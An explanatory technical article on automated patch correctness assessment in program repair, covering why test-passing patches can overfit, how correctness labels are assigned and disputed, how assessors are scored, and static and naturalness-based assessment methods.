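# Automated patch correctness assessment: judging whether a test-passing program repair is right

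## Why a repair that passes its tests can still be wrong

Automated program repair (APR) is a branch of software engineering in which programs propose source code changes, called patches, to fix bugs. The research tools of the early 2010s found patches largely by trial and error. Newer systems generate them with large language models, and some of these systems are coding agents that read a repository, edit its files and run its tests on their own. Most repair systems judge a patch by running the project's tests, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Automated patch correctness assessment tries to catch such patches.

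Many repair tools use a scheme called generate-and-validate, which Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) describe in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The tool starts with a program and a test suite in which at least one test exposes the bug. It modifies the program in many ways and searches the resulting candidates for one that gives the right output on every test. A patch that does so is called plausible.

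GenProg, the tool that the early critics examined most closely, runs this search by imitating evolution. As Smith, Barr and colleagues describe it in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), GenProg edits the program at statements that run when a test fails, either deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each variant by a weighted count of the tests it passes, then recombines and mutates the better ones until one passes every test or time runs out. The tests are the only part of this loop that carries information about what the program is for.

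Take a function, clamp(x, lo, hi), that should force a number x into the range from lo to hi. Its author forgot the upper end:

```
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo:
        return lo
    return x
```

The project has three tests, all of which use `hi = 10`, and one of them fails. Two patches each add a single check before the last line. The correct patch adds `if x > hi: return hi`, and the overfitting patch adds `if x > hi: return 10`.

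| Call | Intended result | Buggy program | Correct patch | Overfitting patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clamp(5, 0, 10), a test | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| clamp(-3, 0, 10), a test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clamp(15, 0, 10), a test | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| clamp(150, 0, 100) | 100 | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| clamp(7, 0, 5) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Both patches pass every test, so both are plausible. A human developer would be unlikely to write the constant, because they would see the function's name and the parameter hi as well as the failing test. A search guided only by the number of passing tests has no basis for choosing between the two patches.

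*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026) defines plausible, correct and overfitting patches formally. Let T be the test suite, φ the specification, which states the intended result for every permitted input, and P′ the patched program. The patch is plausible if P′ passes T. It is correct if P′(x) satisfies φ(x) for every x in the domain of φ. It overfits if it is plausible but P′(x) violates φ(x) for some x outside T. For the second clamp patch, the call clamp(150, 0, 100) is such an x.

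A patch can overfit by leaving part of the bug in place or by breaking something that used to work, and *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) uses this distinction in its classification of overfitting. The constant 10 is an incomplete fix, but it breaks nothing that worked, because it changes the result only when x exceeds hi, where the buggy program was already wrong. The patch "if x > 10: return 10" would still pass all three tests, but it would also introduce a regression, since clamp(50, 0, 100) correctly returned 50 before and would now return 10.

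### How common the problem turned out to be

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi and colleagues reran the 414 patches behind that figure and found that 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test in the suite used to validate them, leaving only 110 plausible patches. The test harness had missed these failures. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, not the image it produced. For the language PHP, the patched interpreter itself ran the script that decided whether the patch had passed.

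Five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 bugs. The other 105 patches overfitted. Of all 110, correct or not, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Typically, a tested input wrongly triggered a safety check, and the patch removed the check. The tests then passed because none of them needed the check to trigger correctly. In libtiff, this reintroduced a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 of the bugs and plausible ones for 27, at least as many as GenProg or either of the two other tools under study.

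They also fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg probably found no correct patches with the better tests because its limited set of edits rarely contained one.

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting under tighter control, on much smaller programs. They collected 998 buggy versions of six exercises from a beginners' C course. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and a tool generated the other, with manual help where needed, to cover every branch of a model solution. They used GenProg to repair each program against the instructor's suite, then ran the other suite on the result. Every patch passed the instructor's suite by construction, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of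 the tests in the other suite (mean 68.7%). Repairing against suites with higher coverage gave better patches. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the repair tools did not do significantly better than the students. The exercises are only about 20 lines each, so the percentages are weak evidence about industrial code, but running the same patch on both suites isolates the effect of selecting it with one of them.

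GenProg is long out of date, but test overfitting persists. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) documents it in repairs by large language models.

### Where the right answer comes from

A tool can easily generate thousands of extra test inputs, but it also needs the correct output for each one. For example, it can run clamp(150, 0, 100) on the patched program and record the result 10, but it cannot detect that 10 is wrong without an expected output to compare it with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the expected outcome. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual candidates: an existing assertion, a newly written test of the requirement, a reference implementation, or a human reviewer. It also notes that running more tests samples more of the program's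 behaviour but does not verify the expected outcomes.

Developers have already fixed the bugs in a research collection, so their fixes can be used to judge other patches. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, use the developers' fix, called the reference patch, as ground truth. They adopted an earlier method from Shamshiri and colleagues and named it Random testing with Ground Truth (RGT). It generates random tests from the developers' version and runs them on the candidate patch. On clamp, it would soon draw an input with hi = 100, get 100 from one program and 10 from the other, and flag the patch. Ye and colleagues offer RGT as a help to scientists who evaluate repair tools. It can't assess a patch for a new bug, because there is no reference patch yet.

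A new bug has no human fix to compare a patch against, so an assessor must rely on indirect evidence. It can check whether the patch returns a constant where the function has a parameter for that value. It can also compare how the program runs before and after the patch. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) does this, on the reasoning that a correct patch should change passing runs less than failing ones. Or it can learn from earlier patches already labeled correct or incorrect, as the classifier in *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) does. The 2019 paper also cites a comparison in which techniques with an additional oracle, drawn from the human fix, had significantly higher precision than techniques without one. RGT needs the human fix, so a good score for it doesn't show how well patches for new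 bugs can be assessed.

Even the reference patch is only evidence of what the program should do. In the call clamp(5, 10, 0), the caller has swapped the bounds. The function returns 10 if the new check comes after the old one, and 0 if it comes before. The two versions agree on all calls with the bounds in the right order, and nobody specified what this one should return. An automatic comparison with the developers' version would still report a difference, and an assessor that treated every difference as an error would reject a correct patch. Disputes over such cases are one source of errors in the correctness labels the field relies on.

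### Scoring an assessor

An assessor can err by accepting an overfitting patch (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Describing both errors takes two rates: correct-patch recall, the share of correct patches that the assessor accepts, and overfitting-patch recall, the share of overfitting patches that it rejects. Neither rate is useful alone, because an assessor that accepts everything has a correct-patch recall of 100%, and one that rejects everything has an overfitting-patch recall of 100%. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, and it matters most to the people who use those patches.

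Papers differ on which class they call positive. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct patch as the positive case, so a "false positive" is an overfitting patch classified as correct. RGT looks for overfitting patches, so its "false alarms", of which Wu and colleagues count six, are correct patches flagged as overfitting. "Recall" can therefore mean either the share of correct patches accepted or the share of overfitting patches detected, and readers need to check a paper's definitions before comparing its numbers with another's.

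Precision depends on the assessor and also on the patches it receives. Let p be the share of correct patches among those that arrive, t the correct-patch recall, and f the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of overfitting patches that the assessor accepts (one minus the overfitting-patch recall). Correct and accepted patches make up pt of the total; overfitting and accepted ones make up (1 − p)f. Hence

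precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an assessor accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of overfitting ones, and we run it on 1,000 plausible patches. If half are correct, it accepts 450 correct patches and 100 overfitting ones, a precision of 82%. If only 100 are correct, the same assessor accepts 90 correct patches and 180 overfitting ones. Its precision drops to 33%, so a developer who trusts the patches it accepts will be wrong two times out of three.

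The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted patch is correct equal the odds before assessment, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. The imaginary assessor improves the odds by a factor of 4.5, whatever proportion of the patches it receives are correct. An assessor that decides by coin toss has t = f and leaves the odds unchanged, so its precision is p. To reach a precision of 90% when one patch in ten is correct, an assessor with t = 0.9 could accept at most about 1.1% of overfitting patches.

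Low base rates occur in real data. Wu and colleagues describe a set of 1,988 plausible patches from a Java repair tool called PraPR, of which 83, or about 4%, are labelled correct. On that set, the imaginary assessor's precision would be about 16%. Evaluation sets often have a higher share of correct patches. Williams and colleagues point out that some studies have added human-written patches to raise that share, and others have balanced the classes artificially. Precision on such a set overstates the precision to expect in real use, even if t and f stay the same, and whether they do has to be measured.

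### The argument from undecidability

In a paper for the new-ideas track of the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, Al-Bataineh argues that overfitting follows from a limit of computation, so no assessor, however good, could end it. Researchers usually blame weak test suites, which implies that better engineering will cure the problem.

Rice's theorem, a result of computability theory, applies to properties of what a program computes rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Satisfying a given specification and being equivalent to a given reference program are both such properties, so the limit holds even when the developers' fix is available. Every assessor, whether it consists of tests, static analysis or a trained model, must therefore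 fail to judge some programs correctly. Al-Bataineh illustrates this with a function whose loop halves n when it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, until n reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop always ends, and the automatic termination prover he tried returned "unknown".

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that answers correctly for all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular patches or assessors that sometimes decline to answer. Al-Bataineh lists decidable cases, including a finite set of inputs that a machine can enumerate, verification up to a fixed bound, and code without loops. He also denies that repair tools are useless or that overfitting cannot be reduced. The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so an assessor that erred on one patch in a million would be consistent with it.

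A further difficulty is the lack of a specification, as clamp shows. The function has no loop and, with ordinary machine integers, finitely many inputs, so a solver could judge both patches if it were given the rule "return hi when x exceeds hi". The constant 10 passes the tests because nobody supplied that rule. Al-Bataineh's slides attribute this obstacle to Rice's theorem as well, saying that no oracle can infer true intent from tests. That seems mistaken, because three tests would be compatible with endlessly many functions even if every property of programs were decidable. The paper's abstract is more careful and starts from the absence of full specifications, which is probably the trouble with most everyday patches.

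Al-Bataineh proposes replacing the verdict of correct or overfitting with a risk figure, the proportion of the input domain that remains unverified. This figure is informative when a proof covers part of the domain, but it hardly helps when there are only tests. Three calls to clamp verify a tiny fraction of its inputs, so the figure is close to 1 for both the correct patch and the constant one.

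## How patches come to be labelled correct or overfitting

Correct-patch recall, overfitting-patch recall and precision all compare an assessor's verdicts with labels assigned beforehand. If a label is wrong, a right verdict counts as an error, and vice versa. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) traces almost all labels to three sources: a match with the developers' fix, which labels a patch correct; a failed compilation or test, which labels it incorrect; and a human reviewer, who can decide either way.

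Nafis also counted the labels in a public archive of 55,466 patches. The patches came from fourteen language model configurations, including GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model fine-tuned for program repair. They target bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests and developer fixes. Researchers have used Defects4J to evaluate most assessors.

| Source of the label | Label | Patches |
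|---|---|---|
| Match with the developers' fix | Correct | 1,305 |
| Failure to compile or failed test | Incorrect | 50,449 |
| Human review | Correct | 239 |
| Human review | Incorrect | 1,302 |
| None | Unknown | 2,171 |

Test failures are enough to label 91% of these patches, but an assessor receives only patches that pass, so the labels for those have to come mostly from matching and review. Matching recognises only patches written the same way as the developers' fix. Of the 257 correct patches that Ye and colleagues collected, 160 were identical to that fix apart from formatting and comments. The other 97 were labelled correct because an analyst thought they behaved the same as the fix. The analyst was usually on the team whose repair tool had produced the patch, and so had a reason to be generous.

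### Building the Defects4J collections

Researchers rarely label a large set of patches from scratch. Ye and colleagues reused the labels they found in the published material of 14 repair tools or obtained by writing to the tools' authors. They converted the patches to a common format by hand and discarded any that no longer applied to the code or failed its tests, which left 638. Another widely used collection contains 902 patches from 19 tools. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* attributes the collection's labels to the tools' authors, whereas *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) attributes them to the people who compiled the collection.

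Few of the patches that repair tools produce are correct, especially when a tool keeps searching after its first plausible patch. Most tools stop there, but PraPR tries every candidate in its search space. *Attention* (2022) merged PraPR's 1,988 plausible patches with earlier collections, and about one in ten patches in the merged set is correct. The same researchers made a balanced version by keeping all the correct patches and randomly drawing an equal number of overfitting ones.

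Other groups made up the shortfall with developer fixes. *Invalidator* (2023) combined two earlier collections and added 223 developer fixes. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) added 965.

| Collection | Patches | Correct | Share correct | Developer fixes among the correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tools | 638 | 257 | 40% | none |
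| 19 tools | 902 | 248 | 27% | none |
| Earlier sets merged with PraPR's patches | 2,760 | 271 | 10% | none |
| The same, balanced by sampling | 542 | 271 | 50% | none |
| Two earlier sets plus developer fixes (2023) | 1,028 | 469 | 46% | 223 |
| Several earlier sets plus developer fixes (2026) | 2,274 | 1,105 or 1,169 | 49% or 51% | 965 |

The last row gives two totals because the 2026 paper's text and table swap the figures for correct and overfitting patches. With either set of figures, developers wrote more than four fifths of the correct patches, and repair tools wrote all the overfitting ones. A classifier could do well on such a set by learning to recognise developer-written code, which would not help it choose between two machine-written patches. Without the developer fixes, 11% or 16% of the patches would be correct, depending on which figures are right.

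*APPT* (2023) starts from a more imbalanced pool of 64,293 patches produced by RepairThemAll, a framework for running many Java repair tools. Of these, 98.6% were labelled overfitting. To add correct patches, *APPT* included simple bug fixes from 1,000 popular open-source Java projects and assumed that they were all correct. The 900 correct patches in the RepairThemAll pool match the number that *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports from a manual validation. Ye and colleagues had written that the 66,596 test-passing patches from the same experiment were impossible to assess by hand, so any inspection of individual patches was probably brief.

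Merging collections can also put the same patch in both the training data and the evaluation data. The Invalidator researchers removed training patches that were syntactically equivalent to an evaluation patch, and the 2026 group removed duplicates after stripping spaces and comments. Neither step corrects wrong labels, which carry over with their patches from one collection to the next. Two papers that reuse the same labels can therefore agree because they share the same wrong labels.

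### How far reviewers agree

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) recruited 35 professional Java developers to check the labels that repair tools' authors had given to 189 patches from eight tools. Each developer saw the generated patch next to the reference patch, along with the source code and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

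Five developers judged each patch. All five agreed on 118 of the 189 patches, calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct, and a majority agreed on 187. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, averaged 0.69 between pairs of developers, which statisticians conventionally call substantial. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them why, and five of the eight who replied changed their answer to the majority's.

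The tool authors' labels matched the developers' on 89% of the 118 patches where the developers were unanimous. That figure overstates how reliable the authors' labels are for correct patches, because most patches in the sample were incorrect. Of the 187 patches with a majority verdict, the authors had labelled 43 correct, and the developers judged 10 of those incorrect. The developers judged only two patches correct that the authors had labelled incorrect.

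The pattern fits authors who are lenient towards patches, though the developers may have made some of the errors. Each developer had at most an hour to judge 27 patches, a little over two minutes per patch. They also did not maintain the projects, so their consensus is not the unwritten specification, as Wu and colleagues point out. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) found less disagreement when 27 undergraduates checked 174 patches that tool authors had called correct. Three students judged each patch, and a majority rejected six of the 174. In Ye and colleagues' set, analysts had judged 97 patches equivalent to the fix, and random testing later showed that ten of those labels were wrong.

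One patch for the Defects4J bug Chart-3 has received nearly every possible label. The bug is in a charting library whose time series store their smallest and largest values alongside the data. When the program copied part of a series, the copy kept the smallest and largest values of the full series. The developers' fix clears both values in the copy. The repair tools Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg produced a different patch, which recalculates the values whenever the program adds an item to a series.

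Arja's team labelled this patch correct, DeepRepair's team labelled it overfitting, and jGenProg's team labelled it unknown. The developers in Le and colleagues' study judged it incorrect. Ye and colleagues later emailed the DeepRepair and jGenProg teams, who eventually agreed that the patch was correct. But in Le and colleagues' study, DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch and the project's own fix behave differently, had found such an input for this patch. The later consensus can be right only if that difference doesn't matter.

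Reviewers can also agree with each other and still contradict earlier reviewers. Nafis and a second annotator judged 104 patches separately and gave the same answer on every one. They counted a patch as correct only if it behaved like the developers' fix on every input that could reach the method. The archive's reviewers had accepted 30 of these patches as correct, and the pair rejected 13 of those. Much of this conflict was over what "correct" should mean. In several cases, the patch differed from the developers' fix only in the text of an error message or the order of floating-point operations, which many developers would ignore.

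### Comparisons that missing labels leave open

Many patches have no label, and researchers usually handle them by convention. *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment* (2022) kept only patches whose correctness had been established. Other studies count unreviewed patches as incorrect or trust the tests. Nafis asks whether this choice can change the result of a comparison.

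Suppose two methods, A and B, each pick one patch for each of four bugs, and the method with more correct picks wins.

| Bug | A's pick | B's pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known to be correct | Known to be incorrect |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 3 | Patch a, unreviewed | Known to be incorrect |
| 4 | Known to be incorrect | Patch b, unreviewed |

Let a be 1 if patch a is correct and 0 if it is not, and define b in the same way. A scores one point on bug 1 and a points on bug 3, while B scores b points on bug 4. Bug 2 adds the same amount to both. The difference between their success rates is therefore

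(1 + a − b) / 4.

The difference between the methods is largest, at 50 percentage points, when a is correct and b is not. It is zero when b is correct and a is not. Nafis calls a comparison decided if the same method wins under every possible assignment of the unknown labels, and open otherwise. This comparison is open because the methods tie under one of the assignments.

Suppose there is time to test only one of the two unreviewed patches. If a test shows that b is wrong, A's lead is (1 + a)/4, which is at least 25 points, so A wins whether or not a is correct. If a test shows that a is wrong, the lead is (1 − b)/4, which could still be zero. Only b is therefore worth testing, and the existing labels are enough to establish this.

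A patch that fails a sound test is wrong, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove a patch correct, as the clamp patch with the constant 10 showed. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* therefore called the 7,558 patches that survived its generated tests only "likely-correct" and didn't use them as correct examples in training. In Le and colleagues' study, all 27 patches that DiffTGen flagged were incorrect according to the majority of developers, but the tool caught fewer than a fifth of the incorrect patches. Labelling every patch it didn't flag as correct would have produced a kappa of about 0.08, barely better than chance.

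Testing therefore cannot settle some comparisons. Without bug 1, the difference in the example becomes (a − b)/3. Tests can only set a or b to 0, and if both are 0 the methods tie. Settling the comparison would require evidence that one of the patches is correct, such as a review of a, and then a test that refutes b.

The same reasoning covers any number of bugs. Each patch's weight is the probability that A picks it minus the probability that B picks it, all divided by the number of bugs. A's success rate minus B's is the sum of the weights of the correct patches. This difference is lowest if the unknown patches with negative weights are all correct and those with positive weights are all incorrect, and highest in the opposite case. Testing narrows the range between these two values towards the value the difference would have if every unknown patch were incorrect. If that value is zero,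 testing alone can never show whether A or B has the higher success rate.

Nafis applied the method to the RepairLLaMA archive, comparing 16 baselines with a learned selector that ranks patches without reading the code, using only which configurations produced each patch and how highly they ranked it. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label, and the available labels were enough to decide 12 of the 16 comparisons. The other four were with the selector's closest baselines: three simplified versions of the selector and the top patch from the best single configuration. Counting unlabelled patches as incorrect would have shown the selector beating its simplified versions by 1.02, 1.84 and 3.11 points, but the labels could not support any of these wins.

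Under that convention, the selector tied with the best single configuration, so no amount of testing could have settled the comparison. Three rounds of tests used 34.7 hours of computing and left it undecided. Rerunning near-identical copies of the developers' fixes settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some patches recorded as failures were correct. With all the new evidence, the selector won all 16 comparisons, but two wrong labels would be enough to reopen either of the two closest. Reopening any of the original 12 would take at least 29 wrong labels. Each comparison covers only one fixed set of patches. On RepairBench, a different set, the selector lost to a simple rule that picks the patch the models generated most often.

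The same problem can affect rankings of assessors. Williams and colleagues chose two patch sets to reflect ordinary use of repair tools. One comes from the RepairLLaMA archive, and they say two independent reviewers labelled it, with a third resolving disagreements. According to Nafis, 79 of the overfitting labels, about three quarters, were assigned without review. Once someone had found a correct patch for a bug, other patches for that bug were automatically labelled overfitting. If those 79 labels are treated as unknown, either assessor could be the better one in each of the ten pairwise comparisons among the five tested on the set. The largest gap in balanced accuracy, the average of the two recall rates, was 10.23 points with the original labels, but it could be anywhere from −11.45 to +42.32 depending on what the 79 labels should be.

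### Correct patches recorded as failures

A failed test shows that a patch is wrong only if the harness ran the test properly. The harness behind GenProg's early results missed real failures, and a harness can also record failures that never happened. Nafis found a way to detect such false failures without running anything, based on the fact that language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly. When the whole fix lies inside the method that the model rewrites, an exact copy must pass, so if the archive records it as failing, the harness or the record is wrong.

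The archive lists 201 of 1,871 exact copies for Defects4J bugs as failing, and these errors are spread unevenly across models. On the 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA produced copies, it lists 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's false failures are recorded as compilation errors. A broken project build can't explain them, because other patches from the same configuration for the same bug usually compiled. Nafis reran 80 copies recorded as failing, and of the 71 runs that reached a verdict, 68 passed.

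He also reran a random sample of 160 other failures from the five configurations with the highest error rates. Of the 152 reruns that produced a result, 147 failed again, so most recorded failures are real. The errors still matter when scores are close. On HumanEval-Java, a set of small single-method tasks, GPT-4 had solved seven more bugs than RepairLLaMA. Correcting for the failed copies cuts that lead to three.

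## Evidence from the text of the patch: hand-designed features and code naturalness

A reviewer can spot the constant 10 in the overfitting clamp patch without running anything. Static assessors are designed to automate this kind of reading. They examine the patch and the surrounding code for properties that are more common in overfitting patches than in correct ones. They are fast because they run no tests. In *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*, a static classifier took 13 seconds per patch, while an assessor that runs the program took about 30 minutes.

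### Forbidden edits

Most of the plausible GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues examined only deleted functionality, so an obvious remedy is to forbid such deletions. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, by Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, lists edits that a repair tool should never make, whatever the bug. These anti-patterns include deleting a control statement such as an `if`, deleting the update of a loop counter, and adding an early exit. A repair tool can skip them during its search, or an assessor can reject finished patches that contain them.

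In *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, adding anti-patterns to the tool jGenProg2 cut the number of plausible patches it produced for 14 bugs from 67 to 29. That helps only if the correct patches survive. In *Attention*, anti-patterns accepted 67% of the overfitting patches and 85% of the correct ones in the collection of 902 patches from earlier tools. On PraPR's 1,988 patches, they accepted 81% of the overfitting patches and only 66% of the correct ones, which lowered the share of correct patches from 4.2% to 3.4%.

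One correct PraPR patch disables an `if` statement by replacing part of its condition with `false`. The rule against deleting control statements rejects this patch, even though the statement needed to be removed. An overfitting patch for another bug replaces the call `calculateBottomInset(h)` with `h`, and no rule covers that edit.

Anti-patterns can't separate the two clamp patches either, because these rules concern the type of edit and the mistake is in the value returned. Each patch adds a return before the last line, so the rule against early exits, read literally, rejects both. The other rules accept both.

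### Distance from the buggy code

Most of a buggy program is usually right, which suggests that a correct patch should change little and resemble the code it replaces. Researchers have tested this idea with scores from three repair tools. S3 measures how much the patch changes the program's syntax tree, which represents how statements and expressions nest. ssFix compares the tokens (names, symbols and keywords) of the buggy and patched code. CapGen multiplies three similarity scores, one each for the change's syntactic context, its variables and its dependencies on other code.

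On clamp, a tree comparison that looks only at the shape of the code gives both patches the same score, because each inserts one condition and one return. A simple token comparison counts how often each name or number occurs in the function, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. A cosine of 1 means the counts are in identical proportions.

| Version | clamp | x | lo | hi | 10 | Similarity to the buggy version |
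|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct patch | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.945 |
| Overfitting patch | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.964 |

The overfitting patch scores higher. The bug was that the function hardly used `hi`, so the correct patch differs from the buggy function by using `hi` more.

*Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2020) found static features "generally effective" on the 902 patches. When *Attention* ranked those patches by similarity for each bug, the first correct one came, on average, between positions 2.1 and 2.8 in a list of about nine. On PraPR's patches, ranking by similarity did worse than a random order. The first correct patch came, on average, between positions 6.3 and 7.2 in lists with a mean length of 9.6. A random order would have put it at position 5.3 or earlier on average, since a single correct patch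 among n has an expected position of (n + 1)/2.

The older result may have depended on which tools generated the overfitting patches. Tools that imitate evolution, such as Arja and jGenProg, often insert or replace whole statements, so their wrong patches tend to be large. In the collection of 902, overfitting patches had an average S3 distance of 26, compared with 12 for correct ones. PraPR changes a single line, so even its wrong patches are small. On the ssFix and CapGen scores, they were slightly closer to the buggy code than the correct patches were, though the difference was not statistically significant.

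These scores also depend on how a patch is written. For the bug Chart-13, PraPR changed an `if` condition to `false`, which has the same effect as deleting the whole block. The tree distance is 6 for changing the condition and 51 for deleting the block.

### ODS: learning the warning signs

Instead of fixing the rules in advance, the team behind ODS, the static classifier timed at 13 seconds per patch, had a program learn them from labelled patches. ODS, short for Overfitting Detection System, works on Java. It compares the syntax trees of the buggy and patched files, lists the edits that turn one into the other, and describes the result with 202 features in three groups:

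- **Code description (150).** Fifty yes-or-no features record things such as whether the code uses a global variable, contains a particular operator or inserts a statement. ODS computes them for the changed statements, for up to three statements before them and for up to three after.
- **Repair patterns (26).** These record familiar kinds of fix, such as wrapping code in an `if`, adding a null check or moving code. They come from a manual analysis of 395 developer fixes in Defects4J.
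- **Context (26).** These cover the types of the statements around the change, whether similar variables nearby have guards, and whether the class has unused variables.

ODS passes these features to a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and outputs a probability that the patch overfits.

The main training set contained 8,299 machine-generated patches as overfitting examples, all of which had failed tests generated from the developers' version, and 2,003 developer fixes as correct examples. To balance the classes, the team generated more correct examples from the developer fixes. Because only the overfitting examples came from repair tools, the classifier could have learned in part to distinguish machine-written patches from human ones.

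The table gives the results of four tests. The last column is correct-patch recall divided by the false-acceptance rate, the factor by which assessment improves the odds that a patch is correct.

| Patches tested | Training data | Overfitting patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Improvement in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 902 from 19 tools | Other patches in the same collection | 620 of 654 | 182 of 248 | 14 |
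| 139 from an earlier study | Main set, without the project under test | 70 of 110 | 24 of 29 | 2.3 |
| 10,024 from 26 projects | Main set, without the project under test | 5,808 of 8,299 | 1,398 of 1,725 | 2.7 |
| 1,309 from PraPR | Model as released by its developers | 1,034 of 1,263 | 14 of 46 | 1.7 |

The first three rows come from the ODS team and the last from *Attention*. The first result is far better than the others, probably because other patches for the same bugs could appear in the training data. A further experiment supports this explanation. ODS classified 93.7% of the patches correctly when the team split the main set at random, but only 71.9% when the team held out whole projects. In the random split, the context features alone reached 89.3%. Many of them describe the place where the patch was made, so they may have helped ODS recognise bugs from its training data.

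Even in the held-out tests, patches that ODS accepted were more likely to be correct than patches overall, so some of what it learned carries over to new projects. In the test on 26 projects, 36% of the accepted patches were correct, compared with 17% of all the patches. But developers wrote all the correct patches in that test, so ODS may have been partly recognizing who wrote a patch. In the PraPR test, where a machine wrote both the correct and the incorrect patches, ODS accepted fewer than a third of the correct ones.

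PraPR's edits often leave most of ODS's features unchanged. For the bug Chart-26, PraPR produced 103 plausible patches, and ODS accepted 23 of them, only two of which were correct. Eleven of the 23 replaced one method call with another. ODS also rejected patches for the bugs Math-70 and Math-73 that were identical to the developers' fixes. These patches switched to another version of a method with the same name, and ODS had no feature for that change.

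*Attention* also reports that ODS rejected over 40% of the developer fixes in Defects4J. In the ODS team's own test on held-out projects, ODS had rejected 19% of developer fixes. PraPR's small edits can't explain that difference, because PraPR didn't write these patches.

Hand-designed features let people inspect what the classifier learned. In the training data, correct patches more often changed a single line, moved existing code or resembled the code around them. Overfitting patches more often used constants and global variables, added control statements or removed whole `if` blocks. In a Java version of clamp, ODS could use the constant 10 as evidence of overfitting. But both patches add a control statement, which counts against the correct one too. A constant can also be correct, since returning 100 would be the natural fix if the function were meant to cap percentages.

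These figures predate 2025, and later comparisons have lowered expectations. Williams and colleagues tested six assessors, two of them static, on patches collected under realistic conditions. Random selection did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the assessor.

### How surprising the code is

Programmers repeat themselves, which makes much of a program predictable from the rest. Buggy code tends to be less predictable than bug-free code, according to earlier studies cited in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call predictable code "natural" and measure naturalness with a language model, which assigns a probability to each token given the code around it.

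If the model gives the tokens of a patch the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

sum entropy = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ), and mean entropy = sum entropy / n.

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum of negative log probabilities, and an unlikely token adds a lot. The sum also penalises length. With natural logarithms, a patch of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a sum of 6.7, while a patch of five tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a sum of 3.5. The sum favours the short patch, but the mean per token favours the long one, at 0.22 against 0.69.

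In `clamp`, suppose a model has read `if x < lo: return lo` and must now complete `if x > hi: return`. It might give `hi` a probability of 0.9 and `10` a probability of 0.01. Choosing `hi` adds 0.1 to the sum, while choosing `10` adds 4.6. The rest of the inserted code is the same, so the correct patch's sum is 4.5 lower. The existing check for `lo` makes `hi` the obvious continuation, so the model needs no rule about constants.

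Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, measured the change in naturalness with entropy-delta, the entropy of the original code minus that of its replacement. A positive value means the patch made the code more natural. To calculate it, they hid the relevant line from a model trained to fill gaps in code and measured how well each version fitted.

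Their worked example is the bug Chart-4, a missing null check. The original line has an entropy of 1.59 and the developers' version 1.34, so the correct patch scores +0.25. A plausible but wrong patch scores −1.18, and a third patch, which fails the tests, scores −0.39. Ranking by naturalness puts the correct patch first here, but it also puts the patch that fails the tests above the wrong patch that passes them.

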